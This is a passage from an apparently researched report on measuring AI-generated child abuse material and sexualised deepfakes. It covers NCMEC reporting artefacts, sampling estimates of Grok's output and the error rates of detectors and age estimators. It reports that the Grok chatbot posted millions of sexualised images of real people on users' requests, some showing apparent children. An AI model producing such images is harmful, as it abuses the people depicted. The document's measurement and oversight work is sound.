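Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, wrote to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg published its findings. In the letter, Pfefferkorn argues that NCMEC controls the form and had known for about a year that companies meant different things by the checkbox. Pfefferkorn adds that with more specific options, Amazon could have marked its reports as training data from the start, and the public would not have spent six months believing that they showed AI-generated abuse. Pfefferkorn also asks why nobody found out the reason for the increase when Amazon AI Services went from 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000.

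NCMEC replied that it had begun to modernise its reporting systems, which would take several years and allow more detailed reports. But it said that companies decide almost entirely what to include, and that no form can capture information they choose to leave out. It also said that it had learned of the false positives only the previous week.

Amazon's account is slightly different. The company told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would not contain enough information to act on. Both accounts can be true, since NCMEC could not have known from a warning about missing detail that nearly all the reports would be wrong.

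Pfefferkorn is right about the form. Amazon presumably generated these reports automatically, so selecting a "found in training data" option would have taken almost no effort. But Google and Meta told Bloomberg that they had taken steps to distinguish the reports from their AI work, so a company that wanted to be clear could be, even with the existing form.

Pfefferkorn's stronger claim in the letter, that there "never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM" and that companies report very little of it, is harder to accept. It relies partly on a statement to Bloomberg by Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC has since counted about 400,000 such reports for 2025, six times the total for all companies in 2024. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data.

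Most of the 400,000 reports probably arrived after the period the New York Times had covered. Without Amazon's 380,000, the first half of 2025 had between 60,000 and 105,000 AI-related reports, depending on which total is right. That leaves roughly 300,000 or more for the second half. Amazon's reports account for most of the jump that made headlines in July 2025, but not for this later increase. NCMEC's categories do not show how much of the later increase was AI CSAM.

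### Why companies leave AI files unmarked

Companies also make the opposite mistake and leave the box empty when AI did make the file. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* summarises research on this that Pfefferkorn and Shelby Grossman did before the Amazon story broke. Their main finding about platforms is that mainstream ones report the CSAM they discover but do not systematically try to establish, or tell NCMEC, whether it is AI-generated. NCMEC and the police have to work that out.

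*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) draws on interviews with 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025. Only eight worked for online platforms, including AI companies, and three worked for NCMEC. The researchers recruited interviewees mainly through existing contacts and publicly available contact details. Eight people cannot represent the hundreds of companies that report, and companies' practices may have changed since early 2025.

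Companies have convincing reasons for not labelling images as AI-generated in their reports. Pfefferkorn describes several in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*. Most fields on the form are optional, so a moderator with a long queue gains nothing by studying an image for longer. The work is distressing, and interviewees found AI-generated material more violent or extreme than other abuse material. Companies also fear that if a moderator marks a photograph of a real child as AI-generated, the police may give it low priority while the abuse continues.

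NCMEC's file counts also suggest that companies leave most AI-generated files unflagged. NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000. If all of the companies' flags were correct, they marked about 7% of the AI-generated files that NCMEC recognised. The true rate would be lower if both NCMEC and the companies missed some realistic images.

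Amazon alone sent more than a million reports marked as AI-related, but companies flagged few files, probably because Amazon's reports contained none to flag.

Frontline platform staff in the same interviews thought that AI CSAM was still rare on their services. Their estimate deserves some caution, because most interviewees also said that the AI material they saw had obvious signs of being synthetic. People who recognise AI images by such signs will miss the ones that lack them, and so will tend to underestimate the total.

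### A model of the reporting chain

A version of the formula for the IWF's counts applies to companies' reports:

Marked reports = items × probability found × probability reported × probability marked as AI

Suppose users keep 100,000 items of AI CSAM on companies' servers, companies report everything they find, and each report covers one item. In the second year, companies search harder and fill in the checkbox more carefully.

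| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items of AI CSAM | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Probability found | 2% | 6% |
| Probability reported | 100% | 100% |
| Probability marked as AI | 20% | 60% |
| Marked reports | 400 | 3,600 |

Reports rise ninefold although the amount of material stays the same, because each of the two changes triples a probability and the effects multiply. If half the material had disappeared by the second year, reports would still have risen from 400 to 1,800.

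The number of items is also hard to estimate from the number of reports. If there are 3,600 reports, and the probabilities are known only to lie between the values in the table, there could be between 100,000 and 900,000 items.

The probabilities that a file is found, reported and marked as AI-generated have probably all changed since 2023. Companies have been searching in new places. A data scientist at Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, told Bloomberg of a "big shift" in requests for help with cleaning training data. More companies are also reporting. In 2023, more than 70% of AI-related reports came from mainstream social media and storage platforms, and NCMEC inferred that most generative AI companies were not reporting. It attributed part of the rise in 2024 to AI companies that had started to report and to broader reporting practices. Companies could also increase the number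 of files marked as AI-generated about fourteenfold by marking everything that NCMEC's staff now recognise without their help.

The formula covers only reports that really involve AI CSAM. A realistic version needs another term:

Marked reports = (items × found × reported × marked) + reports marked for other reasons

All of Amazon's 1.1 million reports belong to the added term. They would have appeared in the statistics even if nobody had ever made an AI-generated abuse image.

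### Changes in law and technology

Reports of child sex trafficking show most clearly how reporting rules affect CyberTipline figures. The REPORT Act, passed in 2024, required companies to report trafficking and online enticement as well as CSAM, and raised the maximum fines for failing to report. Companies sent 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than twelve times as many. NCMEC calls the increase a direct result of the law and believes the new figures are more realistic, which would mean that the old count missed most of what companies could have reported.

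The Act did not create a separate duty to report AI material, but it may have affected the AI figures indirectly. Conversations in which an offender uses AI to groom a child can now fall under the duty to report enticement. Higher fines also give companies a reason to report borderline material. Companies tended to report when in doubt even before the fines rose. One platform employee told the Stanford researchers that companies report everything "for fear of missing something."

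Other changes have pushed the totals down. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a drop of 15.7 million. NCMEC had introduced bundling, which reduces the number of separate reports generated by a single viral image or video. Coffren (2025) testified to the Senate that reports fell by 7 million even after allowing for bundling, which implies that bundling accounted for about 8.7 million of the drop. Coffren attributed the remaining 7 million to a handful of platforms that reported less and to end-to-end encryption, which prevents companies from seeing what their users send.

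This drop also inflates AI's share of all reports. The 67,000 AI-related reports were 0.33% of the total in 2024. If the total had stayed at 36.2 million, they would have been 0.19%.

Rules in other countries affect the number of reports because 77% of those made in 2025 concerned uploads by users outside the United States. In the European Union, companies have relied on a temporary exemption from privacy rules to scan private messages for CSAM. When the exemption lapses and a company stops scanning, its reports about European users fall, even if those users keep sending the same material.

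The STOP CSAM Act, a US bill reintroduced in 2025, could sharply increase the AI count. It would require companies to indicate, where the information is reasonably available, whether software had created or altered a reported image. Pfefferkorn warns that this wording is broad enough to cover a photograph that someone had only brightened or flipped. Companies that knowingly left the information out could face civil penalties of $50,000 to $250,000, so many would probably label an image as created or altered by software whenever they were unsure.

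### What individual companies' figures add

*OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explains that OpenAI reports both uploads and requests, so the same total can include both a refused request for an abuse image and an uploaded photograph of real abuse. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, according to the New York Times. That is hard to reconcile with NCMEC's revised total of 440,419, of which only about 60,000 can have come from companies other than Amazon. NCMEC may not have classed all of OpenAI's reports as AI-related, or one of the figures may have changed later.

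Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of all those the CyberTipline received. If 1% of them had involved AI-generated files that nobody marked as such, that would be about 110,000 reports, compared with 7,000 in NCMEC's category for generating or possessing AI CSAM. The true percentage is unknown, but because Meta sends so many reports, its labelling could affect the count of AI-related reports more than that of all AI companies combined.

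NCMEC publicly named 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and left the information needed to work out where the offence took place out of more than half of them. Four were AI businesses, including xAI and Amazon AI Services, and NCMEC noted significant improvements from those two in early 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC had told Senator Grassley by August that all eight companies in a Senate inquiry, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, had taken "substantive measures" to fix their reporting.

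Better reports will help the police, but they will also make the 2026 figures hard to compare with those for 2025. If companies had given more detail in their 2025 reports, and a quarter of the 200,000 unclear ones had turned out to involve users who generated or possessed AI CSAM, that category would have grown from 7,000 to 57,000 with no change in what users did. Amazon also says it has improved its scanning to reduce false positives, which could lower the total number of AI-related reports even if AI CSAM became more common.

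### Identified victims

NCMEC also counts the children it knows to be direct victims of AI CSAM, and it knew of more than 275 from 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. Duplicate files and automated reports cannot inflate this number as they do the others, because someone has to identify each child.

The number of identified victims is bound to be far lower than the number of children affected. It includes a child only if NCMEC learns of the case and someone identifies the child. When pupils make fake nude images of a classmate, the school may handle it without contacting NCMEC. The number of victims is also not directly comparable with the 400,000 reports, most of which may not involve an AI-generated image of an identifiable child. NCMEC gives a single total for the two years, so readers cannot tell whether the number of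 identified victims rose between 2024 and 2025.

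## Estimates from random samples of a platform's output

Counts from hotlines and the CyberTipline go up when people search harder or report more. Random sampling avoids this problem. If researchers have a list of every image that a platform published in some period and draw from it at random, every image has the same chance of selection, so the share of abusive images in the sample should be close to the share on the whole list. Of the methods that count images, this is the only one that gives a proportion with a margin of error anyone can calculate. For a share p in a sample of n images, the 95% margin is:

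Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 100 of 1,000 randomly sampled images are sexual, the estimated share is 10%, with a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points either way. Intervals calculated like this contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. The total number of images hardly affects the margin as long as the sample is a small part of that total.

In the IWF's 2023 forum study, staff judged 27% of the images they assessed to be criminal. They did not pick those images at random, so the figure cannot be used as an estimate for AI imagery in general, even with a margin of error. Assessing ten times as many images chosen in the same way would not have solved this problem.

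Researchers draw the sample from a list of images called a sampling frame, which must be complete because an image missing from it cannot enter the sample. They also need a fixed period, since the share of abuse imagery can change within days, and a definition that two people could apply to the same image and reach the same result. To convert the share into a number of images, they need to know how many images the list contains.

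### The Grok estimates

Outsiders can seldom meet these conditions, but they came close with one platform in January 2026. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it in large numbers to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

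The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted since 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprints the group's results. The last column here applies the formula above to them.

| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total | 95% interval |
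|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images, all ages | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The totals imply a list of about 4.62 million images, so each image in the sample stands for 231. The interval for children comes from three steps:

- Share: 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%
- Margin: 1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 ÷ 20,000) = 0.098 percentage points
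- Range: 0.407% to 0.603% of 4.62 million, or about 18,800 to 27,900 images

Both estimates come from the same sample, but the first is accurate to within about 1% of its value and the second only to within about 20%. For rare content, precision depends on the number of examples found in the sample, which here was only 101. CCDH's widely quoted rate of one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds could therefore be anywhere from one every 34 seconds to one every 51 seconds.

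Reports differ by a day on when the period ended. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January, while Gilmour (2026), in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, gives 8 January. The earlier date is probably right, because the 41-second rate works out only for eleven days, and ending on 9 January would make the period twelve full days.

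### What the interval does not cover

The interval covers only sampling error. Any error in CCDH's total of 4.6 million would make the estimates wrong by the same percentage. If the total were 10% too high, the estimate for all sexualised images would be too high by about 300,000, ten times the sampling margin. CCDH's total agrees well with the one The New York Times got from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X; it is about 5% larger and covers two more days.

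The date researchers collect the images can matter even more. Gilmour reports that by 15 January only 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible in posts on X. If CCDH had drawn its sample from the remaining posts that day, and other kinds of posts had stayed up, it would have estimated about 6,700 images of children instead of 23,338.

Labelling is another source of error. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and to estimate how old the person looked. The model had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged images that belong to the category, so it doesn't show whether the model's mistakes raise or lower the total. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", but this seems to be an overstatement,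 because Red Hot Cyber mentions manual checks only for the images of children. Those checks would remove false alarms but wouldn't find images of children that the model had missed.

The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. They had good legal reasons, but if those steps removed images from the sample, the count of 101 leaves out the most serious ones.

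### Why the New York Times found fewer

The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million (41%) of the 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, the other judged whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand.

If the 525,000 images were a random sample, the margin of error would be 0.13 percentage points. The newspaper did not explain how it chose them, so that calculation may not apply. A random sample of 20,000 images is better evidence than 525,000 images selected because they were easy to collect.

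CCDH's estimate is 1.2 million images higher, and much of the gap arises because CCDH included men and children. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined a separate collection of Grok images and found that women made up 81% of the people shown in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. If that share held for CCDH's images, roughly 2.4 million of its 3 million showed women, or about 2.3 million without the two extra days. The remaining gap of half a million would come from differences in definitions and caution. CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, while the New York Times called its own estimate conservative and counted an image only if both of its models flagged it.

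The Independent attributes to CCDH a figure of almost two million images of women, which would leave almost no gap to explain. But that figure is not in the results table, and it may be the newspaper estimate wrongly attributed to CCDH.

Either way, the two estimates support each other fairly well. Different teams used different models and reached totals that their definitions can largely reconcile.

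### Sexualised, illegal and non-consensual

Neither figure measures how many images were illegal or made without consent. CCDH's definition covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of any "person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", as Engadget quotes it. The craze took off after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, which would meet the definition even though he obviously did not object to it.

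CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs. It therefore could not tell which images were edits of real photographs and which Grok had generated from scratch, whether an original had already been sexualised, or whether the person in it had consented.

Later reports of the number dropped these limits. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident database entry whose summary is labelled "AI generated", describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) calls them deepfakes in its headline, and Red Hot Cyber calls them "sexually explicit". Many of the images were certainly non-consensual. Women complained publicly about pictures of themselves, and Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies calling on Grok came from someone other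 than the author of the post being replied to. But the non-consensual share is unknown, and a picture of an adult in an ordinary swimsuit is not sexually explicit.

Neither X nor xAI responded to the New York Times. A week before the estimates came out, X had said that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity and that it removed such content. Musk had also said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. His statement does not contradict CCDH's count, which includes children in bikinis.

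### Other measurements of the same account

Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok posted from 25 December to 1 January and labelled them with a Google model. The model classified 53% as showing people in minimal attire and 2% as showing someone aged 18 or younger. A manual search of the latter group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

Bouchaud's 30 in 20,000 is 0.15%, less than a third of CCDH's 0.5% for children. Chance cannot explain the difference, because if Bouchaud's sample were random, its 95% interval would reach only 0.20%, while CCDH's starts at 0.41%. The samples cover different periods, and most of Bouchaud's falls before the surge. Bouchaud also counted only females in minimal attire and described the collection as "not exhaustive", so it may not represent everything Grok posted that week.

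The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed everything the account posted over 24 hours in early January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. The New York Times estimate averages about 8,300 an hour over its whole period, and CCDH's averages about 11,400 over its own. A full count of one day has no sampling error, but it cannot show whether that day was typical.

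X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced technical limits on undressing real people on 14 January. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire was down to less than 10% on 13 and 14 January.

The most detailed later measurement is an academic paper, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), which covers just over two million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. One researcher checked all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. In 57 of the confirmed cases the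 user claimed to be the person in the picture, and leaving those out lowers the figure to 2.94%.

The published range of 2.94% to 3.05% thus reflects two ways of counting, not a margin of error. The formula gives a range of 2.9% to 3.2% for the higher figure, but the missing images add more uncertainty. Users or moderators had probably deleted many of the 1,436 images that the researchers could not retrieve, and people may be especially likely to delete abusive ones. The share would be 3.0% if none of the missing images were abusive and 5.8% if all of them were.

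| Measurement | Period | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | Images, with a person in minimal attire |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | Images, sexualised, any person |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% | Images, sexualised, of women |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Below 10% | Images, with a person in minimal attire |
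| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | About 3% | Image conversations, with an explicit request that Grok fulfilled |

Only the two AI Forensics figures use the same measure, and they show a large drop. The 65% and 3% figures cannot be compared, because the 3% is based on a much narrower definition, and Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions. They also have no total for all of Grok's public conversations, so their share cannot be converted into a number of images.

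Some of the study's details are still useful. Nine users accounted for 20% of the confirmed cases. People the labelling model classed as women or as feminine-looking made up 81% of the targets, the same share that Bouchaud found by a different method. The model classed 23% of the targets as private individuals, but it identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time, so the 23% figure is much less reliable.

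### Who has the list

Fontana and colleagues asked X for data in late 2025 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets researchers request public data from large platforms, but X refused. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X had also blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage others.

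Fontana and colleagues had no list to sample from, so they had to approximate one. They used ten accounts to open Grok's public replies page at random times and save the latest conversations, usually about 20 per visit. This gives every moment, but not every conversation, the same chance of selection. Suppose Grok replies 1,200 times a minute at busy times and 120 times a minute at quiet ones. The latest 20 replies cover one second of a busy period or ten seconds of a quiet one, so a conversation at a quiet time is ten times as likely to end up in the sample. If a larger share of requests are abusive late at night, when fewer people are using Grok, the estimate will be too high.

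### How many images rare content requires

Sexualised images were so common in Grok's output that a few hundred images would have been enough to show the scale of the problem. On most platforms the content in question is far rarer. The number of images needed for a margin of 20% of the estimate is:

n = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × (1 − p) ÷ p ≈ 96 × (1 − p) ÷ p

In other words, the sample has to be large enough to contain about 96 cases when the content is rare.

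| True rate | Images needed for a 20% margin | Images needed for a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96 | 384 |
| 1 in 200 | 19,000 | 76,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 96 million | 384 million |

CCDH's sample of 20,000 happened to be about the right size for its figure on children, which was close to 1 in 200. If the rate had been 1 in 10,000, the sample would have contained about two cases. IWF analysts took 28 seconds per image in the 2023 forum study. At that rate, reviewing 960,000 images would take one person almost 7,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

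A sample with no cases still gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. Finding no cases in 20,000 images therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 ÷ 20,000, or 0.015%. A list of 4.62 million images could still contain almost 700 cases at that rate.

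The rule of three also shows a weakness in the study by Fontana and colleagues. They checked every conversation the model had flagged, but only 100 of the 47,398 it had not. Even if all 100 had been harmless, up to 3% of the unflagged conversations, or about 1,400, could still be abusive. Adding those to the 1,526 they confirmed would raise the share from 3% to almost 6%. If they had checked 3,000 unflagged conversations and found them all harmless, the upper limit would have been about 47 abusive conversations.

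### Stratified sampling

Researchers can reduce the work by dividing the list into groups, or strata, and sampling more heavily where they expect to find cases. They then weight each group's result by its size:

Estimated total = (size of group 1 × share in group 1) + (size of group 2 × share in group 2) + …

Suppose a platform has 10 million images, 1,000 of them abusive. A classifier flags 20,000 images, including 800 of the abusive ones. Reviewers check every flagged image and find the 800. They also check a random sample of 200,000 from the other 9.98 million and should find about four abusive images. Each sampled image represents about 50 unflagged ones, so the four add about 200 and bring the estimate to about 1,000.

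With four cases in the second group, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 850 to 1,300. The stratified design needs 220,000 images, while a simple random sample would need 960,000 for a similar interval of about 800 to 1,200. The reduction in sample size depends on how well the classifier finds cases. A poor classifier leaves more cases in the large group, where each one adds a lot of uncertainty, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

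Reviewers need to check the unflagged group too, even though they can spend weeks on it and find almost nothing. Without it, the result is just a count of what the classifier found, and that count will rise whenever the classifier improves.

### Platforms' own measures

Large platforms have complete lists, and some of them publish estimates from random samples. They usually sample views instead of images. Meta calls its measure prevalence and YouTube calls its own the violative view rate, and both are calculated in roughly the same way:

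View-based prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules ÷ all views

Weighting a sample by views is a sensible way to measure how often users come across such content. A post that a million people see counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. This works less well for synthetic intimate imagery, because a picture can do great harm even if only thirty classmates see it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 images on a platform is abusive, and each abusive image gets 10 views while the average image gets 1,000. Abusive images then account for only about 1 in a million views, and estimating that share with a 20% margin of error would require a sample of 96 million views.

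These measures seldom cover AI CSAM or synthetic intimate imagery separately, partly because such images are rare and partly because the categories follow the platform's rules. A platform can ban an image without recording whether AI made it. YouTube's rate combines violations of all kinds. A category for adult nudity groups a synthetic image of a real woman with pornography that its performers chose to publish. For CSAM, sampling at this scale would also require reviewers to view many images to produce a statistic, in addition to those they already view to remove and report material.

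### Private messages and private computers

The Grok account was unusual because it published its images as it made them, while most image generators give the result only to the person who asked for it. Grok also has its own website and app, where users could still generate sexual images in private after X restricted the public account. AI Forensics found that those images could be far more explicit than the ones on X. If some users moved from the public account to the app, part of the drop to below 10% occurred because the sample no longer included their images.

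A company that hosts an image generator could randomly sample its own logs, including images that users never shared. When people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no such logs, so those images can be sampled only if someone uploads them to a platform.

A company that offers end-to-end encrypted messaging may know how many messages its users send, but it cannot view the contents of a random sample. It can examine messages that recipients report, but those are not a random sample, since people who willingly swap abuse images have no reason to report each other.

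## Correcting for errors by classifiers and human reviewers

A random sample helps only if its labels are right. People who label images have to judge whether each one is sexual, shows a child and was generated by AI, and they may also have to decide whether it shows a real person. Published figures often merge these judgments into one label, but each judgment has its own error rate, and different people or programs may make them.

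Errors also accumulate when classifiers are combined. Suppose one classifier identifies 95% of sexual images, another identifies 75% of images of children, and a third identifies 50% of AI-generated images. If their errors are unrelated, all three would correctly flag only 36% of AI CSAM (0.95 × 0.75 × 0.50). The 75% and 50% figures are close to what recent tests have found.

### Hash matching

The industry body Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* describes hash matching as one of the most widely used and effective tools for finding known CSAM. A match shows that a file is identical or similar to one someone has already assessed, so the result is only as good as that assessment.

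For NCMEC's list, those assessments seem very reliable. In 2023 NCMEC hired Concentrix, a content moderation company, to audit 325,885 videos and 213,037 images on its hash list. The moderators confirmed 99.99% of them as CSAM, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*, which leaves about 54 files unconfirmed. They used NCMEC's protocols, so the audit shows that outsiders applying the same rules reach the same answers. It could not measure how much CSAM is missing from the list.

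Even an accurate list can produce false matches. Perceptual hashing treats two pictures as a match if they are similar enough, and a loose cut-off flags innocent images, as Amazon's "over-inclusive threshold" did.

Hash matching can't find a newly generated image, because nobody has assessed it yet. When Google identifies new CSAM, it may create a hash to find later copies, according to its *Transparency Report*. Suppose offenders make 1,000 images and post each one ten times. Even if analysts hash every image as soon as its first copy appears, matching finds at most 9,000 of the 10,000 files. If offenders post each image only once, matching finds none. AI makes it easy to produce new images instead of reposting old ones, so hash matching will probably find a shrinking share of the total.

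### Sexual content

Much of the disagreement about whether an image is sexual comes from definitions, but classifier errors matter too. CCDH's model had an F1 score of 95% in the Grok study. If that score applies to the "sexualised" label, it is compatible with two very different errors:

- The model found every sexualised image, but 9.5% of those it flagged were not sexualised. The true share would be 59%, or 2.7 million images.
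- Every flagged image was sexualised, but the model missed 9.5% of such images. The true share would be 72%, or 3.3 million images.

The range spans 600,000 images, ten times the width of the sampling interval. The finding that sexualised images were very common still holds, but the published total of 3,002,712 is far less precise than it looks.

Conger and colleagues counted an image only if two models agreed. If each model had correctly identified 90% of the sexualised images of women, and their errors were unrelated, both would have identified 81% of them. This supports the newspaper's description of its estimate as conservative.

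### Apparent age

Kireev, Meier and colleagues tested how well software detects whether a picture contains a child in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025). Two researchers labelled 10,000 ordinary web images showing people, body parts, drawings or statues. They found children in 1,675 and could not agree on 63, which they left out of the test.

Amazon's age-estimation service identified 61% to 64% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 2.5% to 5.1% of the others, depending on the rule for turning an age range into a yes or no. The service often failed when a face was hidden or only partly visible. Adding a language model that read the captions raised the detection rate to 75.3% and the false-positive rate to 8.2%.

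Teenagers' ages are the hardest to estimate. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) tested an age-estimation system on 146,735 images. The system's average error was about two years for children under 8 but more than five years for those aged 13 to 18. Its first stage classified a third of 13- to 16-year-olds and 59% of 17- and 18-year-olds as 20 or older.

Age-estimation algorithms are more accurate on clearer photographs. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, the best algorithm in October 2024 misjudged the ages of 13- to 16-year-olds by an average of 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Some of NIST's results are for visa photographs, which show the face more clearly than many abuse images do.

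NIST's error rates can also be misread, because its tests count a false positive when the software takes a young person for someone above the age limit. In a count of CSAM, the same mistake is a false negative, because it leaves out a child. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports a lowest false-positive rate of 1.7%, but for an age limit of 25. With a limit of 18, the software would take far more children for adults.

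A person in a wholly synthetic image has no actual age, so viewers can only judge how old they look. Kireev and colleagues labelled every image by apparent age, partly because many countries' CSAM laws also use that standard. Their two annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But most of these images showed people who were obviously adults or obviously children, so agreement would probably be lower for images of people who look about 18.

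Many of Grok's images were of that kind. The Google model that Bouchaud used estimated the women's median age at 22.5, so an error of five years would move many of them across the threshold of 18. Bouchaud's figure of 2% covers people who looked "18 years old or younger", so it includes some who looked like legal adults.

### AI origin

Detectors of AI-generated images do very well on standard test collections but struggle with images from social media, according to *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou and Papadopoulou, 2025).

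In the newest test, *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images, mostly circulating online in connection with public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. The best detector, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, identified 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs.

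General-purpose models did better than specialised detectors, but some of their advantages would not help with abuse imagery. One model identified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. Surrounding material, such as the text of a post, also helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol identified 62% of the AI images that included it, but only 34% of the same images after cropping. An abuse image set in an anonymous bedroom shows no news event to check and often has no caption.

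*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that detectors trained only on everyday photographs gave lower scores to explicit AI images. Training data also affects false positives. *SSAFE* (2026) compared versions of a detector trained on different collections and found that one correctly passed 98.3% of real photographs, while another passed only 29.7%.

Detectors' accuracy also changes over time. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X. One detector, RINE, identified 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. All six systems became less sensitive, while their false-positive rates stayed fairly stable. If a platform had used RINE to count AI images and the true number of them had doubled over that period, the number correctly flagged would have risen by 5%.

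People are not reliable either. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), participants identified 65.4% of 1,200 synthetic images. Their success ranged from 93% for the easiest image generator to 48.5% for the hardest, so people could recognise far fewer AI images if a harder generator became popular.

| Test | Who or what judged | AI images identified | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
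| Yu and colleagues | Ten visual detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Eight general-purpose models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| *The Synthetic Media Shift* | RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% |
| *The Synthetic Media Shift* | GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% |
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | Three specialised detectors | 0% to 9.2% | 2.5% at most |
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | Four general-purpose models, average | 44.1% | – |
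| *Can You Trust What You See?* | People | 65.4% | – |

Checking for watermarks that generators hide in their images produces few false alarms but misses every image without one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked 200 images from an OpenAI generator and found a watermark in only 36, because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark and most of the images did not have one. None of 200 real photographs tested positive, which puts the false-positive rate below 1.5% by the rule of three.

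### Real people

Investigators often cannot tell from an image alone whether the person in it exists. Bouchaud's model recognised a public figure in 6% of Grok's images, but the other 94% may also include real people, because such a model can recognise celebrities but not somebody's classmates. Investigators therefore need outside evidence, such as the original photograph, the user's request or a complaint from the person shown.

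Nudified photographs are especially hard to detect because much of the picture still comes from a camera. Yu and colleagues compared 20 edited images with the originals and found local changes that most detectors missed, even when they correctly classified the original as real. The same weakness could lead a detector to classify a nudified photograph as an ordinary nude, although none of their examples were nudified images.

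Hotline analysts sometimes recognise a known child victim. The IWF refers a child to the police for identification only if there is enough information, such as a name or school, so in 2023 it saw little risk that the police would end up looking for children who do not exist. But most images lack such details, so the number of referrals is a poor measure of how many AI images show real children.

### Rare cases and false alarms

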